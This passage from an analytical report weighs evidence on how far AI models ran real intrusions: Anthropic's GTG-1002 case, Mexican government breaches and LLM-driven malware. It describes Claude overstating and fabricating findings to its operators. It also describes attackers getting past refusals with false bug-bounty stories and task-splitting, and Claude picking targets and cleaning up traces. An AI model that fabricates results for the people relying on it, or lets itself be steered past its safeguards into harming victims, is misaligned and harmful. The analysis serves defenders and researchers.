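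The 80 to 90 per cent figure doesn't seem to be a share of time, at least in the two examples that give times. Comparing the short times with each other and the long times with each other gives the operator 3 to 5 per cent of the total and Claude 95 per cent or more. The figure could be a rough estimate of labour saved. Graham told Congress that Claude had done the work of a ten-person team managed by one operator, which would be ten elevenths of the labour, or about 91 per cent. He called this a preliminary estimate and gave the 80 to 90 per cent figure as an example of the same effect.

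Counting techniques would also give a figure between 80 and 90 per cent. MITRE lists 26 techniques and sub-techniques in its entry for the campaign, and describes the attackers using Claude Code to do the work in 22 of them (85 per cent). There is no sign that Anthropic counted this way, and such a count would leave out every human approval, because approving a break-in isn't an ATT&CK technique.

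Whatever unit the figure is based on, it has the same limit as Anthropic's study of banned accounts, because the company sees only what passes through its own product. The figure could also leave out most of the work of building the framework, except where the builders used Claude. Unless Anthropic allowed for that work, its figure for the human share is probably too low.

In the blog post that accompanied the report, Anthropic wrote that the operation needed people only sporadically, at "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points per hacking campaign". A campaign here is probably an attack on one organisation, not the whole operation, because in the report operators began "campaigns" by entering a target, and Claude kept separate records for each active one. Thirty attacks with four to six decisions each would mean 120 to 180 decisions if all had run their full course. The real total would be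 lower because most of the attacks failed, perhaps before reaching the later approvals. People may also have made smaller decisions that Anthropic didn't count as "critical".

### The corrected request rate

On 14 November, a day after publication, Anthropic corrected the request rate in its blog post. The post had originally said that the AI made "thousands of requests per second" at its peak. The corrected version says "thousands of requests, often multiple per second", which agrees with the full report. The original rate was at least hundreds of times too high. The correction note lists only one other edit, an added link, so the 80 to 90 per cent figure is unchanged.

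The wrong figure of thousands of requests per second had already spread. Mike Bell, founder of the security company Suzu Labs, repeated it in SC Media's *Anthropic’s AI disclosure* and asked how the group could have paid for so many requests and escaped detection at first. Both questions were reasonable given that figure, but they are much less compelling at the corrected rate.

The correction also matters for the argument about autonomy, because Anthropic uses request rates as part of its evidence. It writes that the tempo "proves the use of an autonomous model rather than interactive assistance". Several requests per second, kept up for long periods, show that nobody was typing each one, but they don't show who or what chose the steps, any more than Slammer's speed did. Anthropic adds that Claude took in far more data than it produced in text, and infers that it was analysing stolen information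 rather than writing explanations for a human reader. This suggests that people weren't following every step, but it leaves open how much of the sequence the framework had fixed in advance.

### Invented results and the need to check them

According to Anthropic, Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data" in its reports to its operators. It reported credentials that didn't work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. Anthropic writes that the operators therefore had to validate all claimed results carefully, and it regards this as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

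This is some of the best evidence against calling the campaign autonomous, because it comes from the company with the most complete records and weakens that company's own headline claim. If the operators couldn't rely on what Claude told them, they still had to check results and decide whether to continue, at least in part. Graham also told Congress that operators had to spend more time on validation and that the attack "still fundamentally required a human operator" at several points.

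But some false results can be caught without a person. A made-up password fails when the agent tries to log in, and the framework tested exploit code using a response from the target, which the model couldn't invent. Deciding whether a document is secret or has been on the victim's website for years takes more judgment. People probably made that check, and it would have mattered a great deal to a spy agency.

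The review times in Anthropic's examples leave little room for careful validation. An operator with two to ten minutes to review up to four hours of work could read a summary but could hardly verify everything in it. The examples may leave out checks done elsewhere, in which case people did more of the work than the figures suggest. Or the operators may often have approved the work without checking much, so that the approvals were real but some involved little human judgment.

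Errors can also inflate the percentage, because Claude generated requests even when it spent an hour following a false lead. If Anthropic relied partly on request volumes, as it says it did, those requests raised the AI's measured share of the work.

### Objections and replies

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, objected that the report contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that other defenders can use to recognise an attack. He took this as a sign that Anthropic didn't want others to challenge its account, according to BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025). BleepingComputer had also asked Anthropic for technical information and received no answer. An offensive security specialist known as djnn similarly complained, in a post quoted by the technology news site The Stack, that the report didn't identify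 the tools, the stolen information or any way to spot an AI agent in a network.

Klein replied through CyberScoop that Anthropic had given the indicators to technology firms, research labs and others it has information-sharing agreements with, but didn't want to release them publicly. Graham later told Congress that the recipients included other leading AI companies. The Debrief suggests that Anthropic may have held back because detailed logs and victims' names could help imitators and complicate police work. These answers are fair for defenders who have such an agreement, but everyone else still has to rely on Anthropic's account.

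Publishing the indicators would have settled less than the critics implied, however. An internet address or a file fingerprint can help to confirm that an attack took place, but it can't show whether a person or a model chose the next server. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the case but asked for more useful evidence: prompts, code samples, failures and how often people had intervened. Outsiders can't get most of this from a victim's network. A month earlier, the security company Volexity had published indicators for another group with suspected links to China, and concluded with high confidence that the group used language models. The Stack reports that Volexity relied on several clues together, such as nonsensical decisions and the pace of the campaign, because no single one was conclusive. Volexity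 was judging only whether the group used AI, which is much easier to determine from outside than the percentage of a campaign that was automated.

Another complaint was that the attackers used familiar tools. Beaumont said that the techniques were "all off-the-shelf" and that defenders could already detect them. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* pointed to an existing package that lets AI agents run more than 150 security tools, though it still needs considerable human expertise. Anthropic concedes in its report that the tools were overwhelmingly open-source, and Graham told Congress that the campaign had produced no fundamentally new techniques.

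In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York universities, said that the attacks were trivial and the orchestration was new. IBM's security researchers, who also noted the lack of detail, thought the important change was that less skilled groups could now attempt such operations. On autonomy, Wilkes has the better argument, because an agent that picks the right old tool for the situation makes more decisions than one that runs a new tool on command.

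Katerina Mitrokotsa, a professor of cybersecurity at the University of St. Gallen, raised a more serious doubt in the same article. She thought that existing frameworks and scripts could achieve similar efficiency, and that the case "aligns more with advanced automation than true autonomy". Anthropic's description doesn't rule this out, since the framework managed the move from one phase to the next. A script can try a list of passwords on a list of servers. Writing code to exploit a newly found flaw is much harder to script in advance, and so is judging which of a company's files a foreign intelligence service would want. If Claude did those things as the report describes, it made some real choices, though we would need the logs to know how many.

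Bell took a handful of break-ins among 30 targets to mean three to five organisations, a success rate of roughly 10 to 17 per cent. He thought this could reflect good defences or the limits of the method. Seun Ajao, a lecturer in data science and AI at Manchester Metropolitan University, suspected that Anthropic had overstated the autonomy, but he counted the low success rate among the details that "ring true". It's hard to say whether the rate is low without knowing how often human teams get into similar organisations, and it doesn't measure how autonomous the campaign was.

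Dan Tentler, of the security company Phobos Group, didn't believe that attackers could get so much more out of the models than everyone else. He asked why the models gave these attackers what they wanted "90% of the time" while other users met refusals, flattery and hallucinations, according to TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* and PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*. He also wanted to see logs. He partly misread the figure of 80 to 90 per cent, which is Claude's supposed share of the work, not the rate at which it obeyed or succeeded. Anthropic also reported that Claude hallucinated, as Tentler would expect. The attackers got around refusals by telling Claude a false story and splitting the work into innocent-looking pieces, and they had invested heavily in a framework that ordinary users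 don't have. This doesn't prove that Claude performed as well as Anthropic reports, but it explains how the attackers could have had better results than someone typing requests into a chat window.

It is also unclear why a Chinese state group would use an American model. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that she would have expected such a group to build its own, and suggested that the hackers wanted to be seen, as a message to Washington. That fits poorly with Graham's testimony that they used sophisticated network infrastructure to avoid detection. If Saade is right, her explanation would change our understanding of the motive, but not of how the work was divided between humans and AI.

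Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the subject. Daniel Card, a security researcher, called the report "marketing guff". Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused the company of frightening people with dubious studies so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. Responding to Chris Murphy, a US senator, he said Murphy was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", meaning rules that favour the companies they are meant to regulate. LeCun worked for a competitor, but Anthropic does have the interest he described. In the report, Anthropic advises security teams to adopt AI for defence, which it sells. Graham called in his testimony for government testing of models and for limits on China's access to advanced chips.

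The report was also embarrassing for Anthropic, which had to disclose that spies had used its product to break into government agencies and had got past its safeguards with simple lies. A company interested only in publicity could have left out the invented credentials, the human approvals and the many failures. The commercial motive is a good reason to distrust the parts of the account that make Claude look powerful, including the percentage, but it gives much less reason to doubt the parts that make Claude look unreliable or dependent on people.

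### Later evidence

Bell wrote that after such a claim the security community would expect indicators that independent researchers could analyse, statements from victims, government confirmation, outside validation of the attack patterns, and more detail on how Anthropic had detected and handled the campaign. He was writing less than a day after the disclosure and acknowledged that this could take time.

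Part of the last item is now public. Graham testified that Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed offensive activity, when one of its automated misuse-detection systems triggered a human investigation. He also outlined why the company blamed China. For the rest, the public record still seems to depend on Anthropic. The technique notes in MITRE ATT&CK's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign (C0062)* cite the company's own report, so the entry records the campaign but does not independently confirm it. The House Committee on Homeland Security, which summoned Graham, also relied on the report. It called the operation "AI-Assisted, Partially Autonomous" in the title of its *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025). The high risk score that Guru and colleagues gave GTG-1002 also comes from Anthropic.

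No victim, government agency or outside investigator appears to have published independent evidence of how the operators and Claude divided the work. Private confirmation may exist, since Anthropic notified victims, worked with the authorities and shared its indicators with other companies. But a victim could confirm the break-in without knowing anything about the operators' approvals.

Anthropic has since become more open about technical evidence. Its next threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), came out in September 2026 and contains indicators of compromise (Martin, 2026, *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*). It covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, after it had shut down GTG-1002's accounts. This shows that a model provider can publish such indicators, which makes their absence in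 2025 look more like a choice than a necessity. David Agranovich, who works on security at Google and previously founded Meta's threat-disruption team, warned after the 2026 report that companies would stop disclosing misuse if nobody encouraged or required them to. He has a point, because without the 2025 report there would be no public figure of 80 to 90 per cent to dispute.

### The campaign on the five roles

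| Role | Who or what performed it | How good the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the objective | People | Good, though the exact orders are unknown |
| Choosing targets | People chose the organisations; Claude chose many of the systems inside them | Good for the organisations, weaker for the systems |
| Planning the next step | Claude and the framework within a phase; people approved the main changes of phase | Unclear how much the framework fixed in advance |
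| Executing it | Mostly Claude, using ordinary tools | Detailed, but only from Anthropic |
| Checking results and deciding whether to go on | Claude for routine tests; people at the main approvals | Good that people took part, poor on how closely they checked |

The campaign was an AI-orchestrated attack, and therefore a hybrid one. Mitrokotsa also called it "a hybrid model", and the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, wrote that it was "not an entirely autonomous attack" because people monitored the agents' work. In terms borrowed from weapons policy, people were in the loop at the main approvals. Between approvals, they were on the loop if they were watching and otherwise out of it. The office hours suggest that somebody was usually at work, but they don't show whether anybody was watching the agents.

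The attack would still be AI-orchestrated if Claude's true share was 60 per cent rather than the reported 80 to 90, as long as Claude planned and carried out most of the steps between approvals. Even a share of 99 per cent wouldn't make it fully autonomous, because people approved the break-ins after launch. The classification depends more on the framework's role than on this percentage. If people had written most of the sequence into the framework and Claude only filled in the details, the attack would be closer to a highly automated AI-assisted one. Anthropic could largely settle that question by publishing the log of one break-in, from the first prompt to the last approval, with the victim's name and the dangerous details removed.

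## The intrusions into Mexican government bodies

Between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, an unknown operator used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 model to break into several Mexican government networks. The stolen data included tax, civil registry and vehicle records. Outsiders know far more about how this operator used AI than about how GTG-1002 did, because this operator left the evidence exposed. Researchers at Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up, were testing new ways to detect attacks when they found publicly accessible files that included long conversations with Claude, according to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026).

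Gambit first reported in February 2026 that the victims were ten government agencies and a financial institution (Paganini, 2026, *Claude code abused to steal 150GB in cyberattack on Mexican agencies*). In its technical report of 10 April, *The AI-Assisted Breach of Mexico's Government Infrastructure*, Gambit gave the number as nine government organisations. SOCRadar's summary of that report, *Claude Code & ChatGPT Used to Steal Millions of Records* (2026), lists them: the federal tax authority (SAT), the electoral institute (INE), Mexico City's civil registry and health department, Monterrey's water utility, and the state governments of Mexico, Jalisco, Michoacán and Tamaulipas. The operator took 195 million taxpayer records from SAT, while the summary lists only a compromised email server for the health department.

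Other security companies have examined similar material. Trend Micro's *Vibe Hacking* uses conversations from an exposed server that the operator controlled and matches the activity to Gambit's case. Oasis Security's *Uncovering Claude-Assisted Attacks on Mexico* (2026) analyses files and AI logs from an attacker's server, dates the start to 27 December and estimates the stolen data at 150 gigabytes. Dragos, which specialises in industrial systems, helped Gambit investigate the water utility.

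It is still unclear who was behind the campaign. Gambit describes a single operator, but Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* refers to "a small group of individuals". Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, linked the server that Oasis examined to a wider set of intrusions that continued into 2026. CloudSEK attributed, with medium confidence, a related server to a group called MexicanMafia, but noted that Gambit's case had no such attribution. If several people shared these servers, the popular claim that AI let one person do the work of a team is weaker.

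### Scripts, agent work and server reports

For part of the campaign, Claude wrote software for the operator. SOCRadar reports more than 400 attack scripts and 20 exploits, each for a different known flaw. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes a 17,000-line program with 49 modules that was the main toolkit inside the water utility's network. Claude wrote all of it and named it "APEX PREDATOR". An attack is AI-assisted when a person runs a program like this and decides what to do with the results, regardless of the program's length.

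Claude Code also worked as an agent. The operator typed a request, Claude responded with commands, and Claude Code executed them. Trend Micro lists the tasks the operator delegated, including mapping internal networks, trying stolen passwords on other machines, searching databases and downloading copies. During the break-in at the tax authority, Claude edited an attack script eight times in seven minutes, according to SOCRadar. A person could have watched but could hardly have reviewed each version, so Claude probably did much of the checking.

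Claude Code can run a script that it has just written, and a recovered script looks the same whether the operator or Claude Code ran it. Sorting the 400 scripts by who ran them therefore requires the conversations or command logs.

GPT-4.1 had the narrower job of analyzing data, including settings and credentials, that a custom program collected from 305 of the tax authority's internal servers. This produced 2,597 structured reports, or about 8.5 per server. The process was largely automated rather than autonomous, because the program fixed the sequence and the model only supplied the analysis. The analysis still mattered. Curtis Simpson, Gambit's chief strategy officer, said that the AI had produced thousands of reports identifying for the operator which internal systems to attack next and which credentials to use. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026)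 adds that GPT-4.1's output supplied the tasks for new Claude sessions.

### Prompts, commands and sessions

SOCRadar and Check Point Research give the same totals from the recovered record: 1,088 prompts from the attacker, 5,317 commands executed by AI, and 34 sessions. That is an average of 4.9 commands per prompt, with 32 prompts and 156 commands per session.

The ratio shows that the operator wasn't dictating every command but did come back to the keyboard often. It doesn't show how much direction each prompt gave, since "continue" and a detailed plan for the next hour each count as one prompt. Commands vary just as much. One might list the contents of a folder, while another starts a script that copies a whole database. The average could also hide a few long runs in which the agent worked alone.

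The operator's 1,088 prompts average about 121 for each of the nine organisations. For GTG-1002, Anthropic reported only four to six "critical decision points" per campaign. The comparison shows how much human input a count of critical decisions could leave out. It doesn't prove that the operator in the Mexican case was more involved, because most prompts aren't critical decisions.

The best-known percentage from the case covers only remote command execution, meaning the commands run on victims' machines. According to SOCRadar, Claude Code generated about 75 per cent of it. TechRadar's *Hackers use Claude and ChatGPT in a significant evolution in offensive capability* describes this activity as both generated and executed, which is a stronger claim, because a person can run a command that a model has written. The figure leaves out the choice of victims and GPT-4.1's analysis. All these totals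 depend on what investigators recovered, so they could miss work the operator did on other machines.

### How the operator steered the agent

Trend Micro concluded from the conversations that the operator "didn't fully delegate operations to the AI agent". Whenever the agent went off course, the operator interrupted and corrected it. Such a correction can change the direction of an entire intrusion, but it adds at most one prompt to the count and nothing to the operator's share of the commands, so the 75 per cent figure doesn't reflect it.

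The operator also relied on Claude for knowledge. SOCRadar reports that the operator asked Claude to explain unfamiliar systems, and Simpson said that the operator asked where else to find government identities. Simpson took this as a sign that some of the attacks were opportunistic. Claude therefore had some influence over the choice of targets, even when the operator made the final decision. An operator who accepts every suggestion leaves most of that choice to Claude, so the number of suggestions the operator rejected would measure control better than the number of prompts.

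The operator claimed to be seeking a bug bounty, which is a reward for reporting security flaws. Claude objected to instructions about deleting logs, replying that "in legitimate bug bounty, you don't need to hide your actions". The operator eventually got past its safeguards, and code was running on a live government server about 40 minutes after the first refusal. Anthropic said Claude continued to refuse some requests after the campaign was under way. These refusals limited what the operator could delegate, but they didn't give Claude control over the whole attack.

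The operator made some decisions well before the break-ins. SOCRadar dates the preparation to November 2025, when the operator already had prompts and approved command patterns in place. If those patterns let Claude Code run matching commands without asking, a single approval in November could have covered hundreds of actions in January. An investigator who counted only the approvals given during the break-ins would miss the earlier one.

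Standing instructions can also make an agent seem to take more initiative than it does. After gaining full control of a civil registry server, Claude extracted stored password data and cleaned up file timestamps without being prompted. Check Point Research notes that these steps were consistent with instructions the operator had set to apply in every session. Claude chose the timing and the details, but a person had already supplied the general method.

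### The industrial gateway in Monterrey

The best evidence of Claude choosing a target comes from the water utility. In January 2026, after breaking into the utility's office network, the operator gave Claude the broad task of gathering information about the internal systems. Claude found a server running an industrial gateway, software that connects office computers to the equipment that runs the plant. Claude recognised what the gateway was for and judged it a valuable target. It then researched the manufacturer's documentation, compiled a list of likely passwords and tried them automatically. None worked, and Dragos found no evidence that the operator reached the industrial equipment.

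According to Dragos, the operator had not previously aimed to attack industrial systems and showed no meaningful knowledge of them. The operator chose the utility, but Claude picked out the gateway inside it, so it would be wrong to record only that people chose the targets.

It is less clear who decided to try the passwords. Dragos worked from more than 350 files, most of them AI-written scripts. Scripts can show what the agent tried, but not necessarily whether the operator first read Claude's assessment and approved the attempt. Dragos says Claude identified the gateway's importance and investigated ways in "independently". This is good evidence for Claude's part in finding the target, but a human may still have approved the attempt.

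The failed login doesn't make Claude's behaviour any less autonomous. SOCRadar says the utility resisted the attack because it had better patching, network settings and password practices. Trend Micro also saw attacks stall because the agent couldn't find a way further into a well-configured network.

### Denials and conflicting statements

Several Mexican bodies disputed Gambit's list of victims. INE said it had not identified any breach or unauthorised access in recent months. Jalisco's government denied a breach of its systems and said only federal networks were affected. SAT gave Claims Journal no immediate comment, but Rankiteo's *Monterrey Water Utility and Civil Registry of Mexico*, a page that compiles incident reports, lists it among the bodies that denied the breach. Mexican officials had said in December that they were investigating breaches at various public institutions, but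 did not make clear whether these were the same attacks.

INE's statement is compatible with a break-in that it didn't notice, but Jalisco's is hard to reconcile with Gambit's findings. According to SOCRadar's summary, the operator controlled Jalisco's virtual servers, including 37 database servers. Oasis Security names Mexico City, Michoacán and Tamaulipas among the targets, but not Jalisco or INE. This is weak evidence against Gambit's findings, since Oasis may have had different files. The disputes cast more doubt on the list of victims than on the account of how the operator used AI. Even if Gambit attributed some of the data to the wrong agency, the conversations would still show how the operator and the AI divided the work.

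The AI companies' statements also differ. Anthropic investigated Gambit's claims, banned the accounts involved and acknowledged that the user had got past Claude's guardrails. This confirmation is valuable because Anthropic has its own records and the admission was embarrassing. OpenAI also banned accounts, but said that its tools had refused to comply with attempts to break its rules. That is hard to reconcile with the 2,597 reports from GPT-4.1. Both could be true if the model refused openly harmful requests but processed the server data because it looked like routine administration. OpenAI made its statement in February, before Gambit published the technical report.

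Gambit had a commercial reason to seek attention. It released its research alongside news that it had raised $61 million. The other companies also sell security services, but Trend Micro and Oasis worked from the operator's files rather than Gambit's press material. Both describe Claude's role more modestly than the headlines did.

### Different labels for different phases

Descriptions of Claude's role vary widely. Oasis calls it a "supporting tool" and Trend Micro says it served primarily as an assistant, whereas Dragos calls it the "primary technical executor". Check Point's *AI attacks are no longer experimental* goes further, calling AI "the operational core of the attack". These descriptions conflict less than they seem to, because Dragos studied the water utility, while the conversations in Trend Micro's account concern six government bodies that the operator compromised between 27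 December and 4 January. An assistant can also execute most of the commands while someone else directs the attack.

The same distinction explains why Sophos puts the campaign in two categories. It classifies the scripts and tools that the models wrote as AI-generated code, and "some aspects" of the campaign as AI-orchestrated intrusion. The search of the water utility's network counts as orchestration because the operator set a broad task and Claude worked out the steps. GPT-4.1's server reports arguably fit Sophos's category between these two, AI-augmented attacks, because it includes using models to extend reconnaissance during an attack.

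The five roles show where the division of work changed:

| Role | Breaking into the tax authority | Analysing its servers | Moving through networks and copying data | Searching the water utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the objective | Operator | Operator | Operator | Operator |
| Choosing targets | Operator | Operator's program, covering servers already breached | Operator, with suggestions from AI | Operator chose the utility; Claude chose the gateway |
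| Planning the next step | Operator and Claude | Fixed in the program | Operator and Claude | Mostly Claude |
| Executing it | Mostly Claude Code | Program and GPT-4.1 | Claude Code and scripts | Claude Code and scripts |
| Checking results and deciding whether to go on | Claude for script errors; operator for direction | Operator, using GPT-4.1's reports | Claude for routine results; operator corrected it | Claude for technical results; operator's part unclear |
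| Kind of attack | AI-orchestrated, under close supervision | AI-assisted | Between AI-assisted and AI-orchestrated | AI-orchestrated |

No single label fits the third phase because the operator sometimes gave Claude a small task and sometimes let it work through a longer one. An analyst could use the conversations to classify each session separately. The term "AI-Assisted" in the title of Gambit's technical report fits the server analysis but understates what Claude did at the water utility.

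The campaign as a whole was a hybrid attack. Claude may have worked without human input from the first survey of the utility's network to the last failed password attempt, but this was only one part of an intrusion that a person had started and continued to direct.

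## Malware that consults a language model while it runs

The operator in Mexico typed 1,088 prompts during the campaign. Some recent malware instead contains prompts that its developers wrote in advance, so no attacker has to be present when it runs. Once on the victim's computer or phone, the malware sends a stored prompt to a language model and runs the commands or code it receives in reply.

Ordinary malware also runs without a human present, but its commands are already in the file. When malware consults a language model, the model writes part of the malware while it runs. How much the model decides depends largely on the stored prompt and varies considerably among the known examples.

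### LameHug

On 10 July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, found fake ministry emails sent to government bodies, according to Security Affairs' *LameHug*. The attachment contained malware disguised as a document. CERT-UA's *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025) calls the malware LameHug, while Google calls it PROMPTSTEAL.

The program poses as an image generator while contacting Qwen2.5-Coder, an openly available model on the Hugging Face platform, in the background. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reproduces two of the program's prompts, one for commands that record details of the computer and its network, and the other for commands that copy documents from three named folders. The malware runs the model's replies "blindly", as Google puts it, and sends the results to the attackers' server.

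People had therefore decided what to collect, where to look and where to put it, and left the model to decide how to write the commands. The two published prompts contain no information about the victim's computer. If they produced different commands in each environment, as Sophos says LameHug did, the differences would have come from randomness in the model's output rather than adaptation. Other versions may have worked differently, since CERT-UA found two variants and Google saw later samples with further changes.

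CERT-UA reports that LameHug was used in attacks on Ukraine's security and defence sector. Google calls it the first malware the company had seen query a language model in live operations. Neither says how many victims there were.

The attribution is less certain than later accounts suggest. CERT-UA linked the activity with moderate confidence to APT28, a hacking group that it says Russian special services control. The law firm Mishcon de Reya noted in *Russian "LameHug" malware uses GenAI to automate attacks* (2025) that CERT-UA gave no reasons. Google and the summary in MITRE ATT&CK's *LAMEHUG* (2026) both name APT28 without qualification. Google may have had its own evidence, but the MITRE entry doesn't mention that CERT-UA had only moderate confidence.

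### PROMPTFLUX

In early June 2025, Google identified PROMPTFLUX, malware designed to evade antivirus software by having Gemini, Google's own model, rewrite the malware's code. One version instructed Gemini to rewrite the entire program every hour but keep the decoy installer, the access key and the rewriting instructions.

Even in finished form, this malware would have let Gemini choose only how its code looked. People had decided what the program would do, and successful rewrites would not have changed that.

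PROMPTFLUX was also unfinished. Its developers had disabled the function for updating the program with Gemini's code and limited how many requests it could send. Google Threat Intelligence Group concluded that the malware was still in development or testing and could not compromise a victim's device or network. Google disabled the assets connected with it.

The same report gives a different impression at the start. It opens with the claim that adversaries are "deploying novel AI-enabled malware in active operations" and then names PROMPTFLUX and LameHug together as the first malware to use language models during execution. The difference between them appears only in a later table, which lists LameHug as "observed in operations" and PROMPTFLUX as "experimental". The table also lists another deployed example, QUIETVAULT, which steals software developers' credentials and uses AI tools already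 installed on the victim's computer to look for more.

Google later found a similar experiment, HONESTCUE, which prompts Gemini to write the code that downloads and starts a second piece of malware. Google Threat Intelligence Group's February 2026 *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* attributes it to a single person or small group and describes it as probably a proof of concept.

### PROMPTSPY

PROMPTSPY, which the security company ESET discovered in February 2026, gives the model more to decide. It runs on Android phones and tries to lock itself in the list of recent apps so that neither the user nor the system closes it. The steps vary between manufacturers, so a fixed sequence of taps would fail on many phones.

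PROMPTSPY instead sends Gemini a text description of the screen and the goal of locking the app. Gemini replies with an action, such as a long press at a certain position. The program performs it and sends back a description of the new screen. This continues until Gemini finds evidence in the description that the app is locked. Together they form a small agent, because the model plans each step and checks the result, but the whole task takes only a few taps.

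Generative AI accounts for "a relatively minor part" of the code, according to ESET (2026). The malware's main purpose is to let its operators see the screen and control the phone remotely. ESET believes the AI component runs before they connect. After that, the operators decide what to open and take.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's May 2026 *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* describes PROMPTSPY in much stronger terms, as a primary example of "autonomous attack orchestration". Google argues that the malware's developers probably meant the component to handle other tasks too, because a separate routine adds the goal to the main prompt. ESET says that the model and prompt are fixed in the code and can't be changed. Both may be right, because a separate routine can add a goal that is itself fixed. ESET's description is the better basis for classifying PROMPTSPY as found, because Google's argument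 concerns what the design would allow, and the only goal in ESET's published example is locking the app.

It is unclear whether PROMPTSPY reached any victims. ESET had not seen it on devices that report to the company and thought it might be a proof of concept. But ESET also found traces of a website that had distributed it and of a fake bank page aimed at Argentina, which suggests that somebody had prepared to use it.

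### How PromptLock became the first AI-powered ransomware

In late August 2025, ESET (2025) reported finding the first known AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock. Ransomware is malware that locks or steals files for ransom. ESET found PromptLock on VirusTotal, where anyone can upload a file for many antivirus programs to check. ESET knew the file was uploaded from the United States, but not who had written the code.

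The malware turned out to be a prototype built by researchers at New York University. Md Raz, a doctoral student and lead author of their paper, said his team had uploaded it during final testing, according to CyberScoop's *NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed ‘PromptLock’*.

| Date (2025) | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 August | ESET announces the discovery, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI-powered PromptLocker ransomware is just an NYU research project* |
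| 27 August | ESET (2025) issues a press release that calls PromptLock a proof of concept |
| 28 August | NYU announces its research, according to NYU's *Cybersecurity News and Insights* |
| 3 September | ESET adds a note that the authors of the NYU study have contacted it |

NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* says that ESET learned of the ransomware's origin "two days later". That fits the date of NYU's announcement, although ESET's note came several days later.

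NYU Tandon and ESET also describe the mistake differently. NYU Tandon's *The crazy, true story behind the first AI-powered ransomware* says that security analysts mistook the prototype for real malware. ESET replied that the news supported its belief that PromptLock was a proof of concept and that its "findings remain valid". ESET has a point, because it had used that term from the start in its press release and had written in its research post that nobody had spotted PromptLock in actual attacks. But a criminal can also write a proof of concept, and ESET had not known that this one came from a university.

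Much of the confusion came from the phrase "AI-powered ransomware", which describes what the code can do but sounds like a report of an attack. CyberScoop and Tom's Hardware both wrote that ESET had claimed to find the ransomware "in the wild", meaning in use by attackers. Raz told CyberScoop that the claim had led to widespread coverage, and he called the upload "a stroke of luck".

A sample on VirusTotal proves only that the code exists and that somebody uploaded it. The uploader could be a victim, a criminal checking whether antivirus programs detect the file, or a doctoral student. To show that an attack took place, investigators need evidence from the victim's side, such as the emails that CERT-UA found in the LameHug case. NYU says its prototype would not have worked outside a laboratory.

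PromptLock stayed on lists of threats after it was known to be a university experiment. Google's November 2025 table marks it as experimental but includes it under a heading about threat actors. In a December press release, reprinted by Channel Post MEA as *ESET Threat Report Warns of Rising AI-Driven Attacks, NFC Threats*, ESET wrote that AI-powered malware had "moved from theory to reality" with PromptLock. Counts of AI attacks based on such lists may therefore include it.

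### What the model decided in the NYU tests

*Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) claims "full autonomy" for a prototype program that always goes through the same four phases: it surveys the computer, looks for valuable files, attacks them and writes a ransom note. A language model writes the code, checks whether it ran correctly and makes the choices within each phase. The tests started with the program already on the machine and ended with the note, so they did not cover the break-in or the ransom negotiations.

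The researchers prepared 30 sets of files, ten each for a personal computer, a company server and an industrial controller. Each set had ten sensitive files among hundreds of harmless ones. The smaller of two openly available OpenAI models found 63 per cent of the sensitive files and the larger one 69 per cent. On the controller, the models found only 38 and 48 per cent respectively, perhaps because a configuration file can be vital to a machine without looking private. Picking these files took some judgment, and nobody had listed them in advance.

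The choice of attack varied much less. The model could choose to copy the files to the attackers, encrypt them or destroy them. Both models chose copying for the personal computer, encryption for the server and destruction for the controller, except in one run where the smaller model chose both copying and encryption for the server. The researchers considered the three usual choices correct, but a three-line rule in the program would have given nearly the same results.

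The larger model often refused to write code that opened private files. On the company server, that step succeeded in only 10 per cent of runs. In one run that the researchers examined closely, the model refused, but the program went on to the next phase, where the model wrote working code to encrypt the nine sensitive files it had already identified. The refusal only made the ransom note less personal. It didn't stop the attack because the program gave the model one task at a time and never showed it the whole plan.

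### Who or what decided

| Role | LameHug | PROMPTFLUX, as designed | PROMPTSPY, locking the app | PromptLock, in tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the objective | People | People | People | Researchers |
| Choosing targets | People chose the organisations and folders | Unknown | People, apparently aiming at Argentina | Researchers chose the machines; model chose the files |
| Planning the next step | Fixed in the program | Fixed in the program | Gemini | Phases fixed in the program; model chose among three attacks |
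| Executing it | Program, with commands from the model | Program, with code from the model | Program | Program, with code from the model |
| Checking results and deciding whether to go on | Nobody | Nobody, as far as is known | Gemini | Model checked its code; program moved to the next phase |
| Use against victims | Yes | None known; unfinished | Unconfirmed | None; research only |

No operator takes part in any of these processes while they run. If "autonomous" means only that, all four qualify, and there are good reasons to use the word that way. Whether a person was present is a question of fact, so answering it doesn't require judging how much choice the model had, which is a matter of degree. However little the model decides, defenders also gain no time from a pause for human approval, and no person can stop a bad command. LameHug would have run any command the model returned, even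 one that deleted the documents instead of copying them.

This test does very little to measure AI's role. Slammer, which used no AI, also had no operator after its release. If LameHug had contained two finished commands instead of two prompts, it would have stolen much the same documents from the same folders, and few people would call the result autonomous. The same change to PROMPTSPY would be much harder, because its developers would need a separate script for each kind of phone. Gemini's role in PROMPTSPY is small, but it does respond to what it finds.

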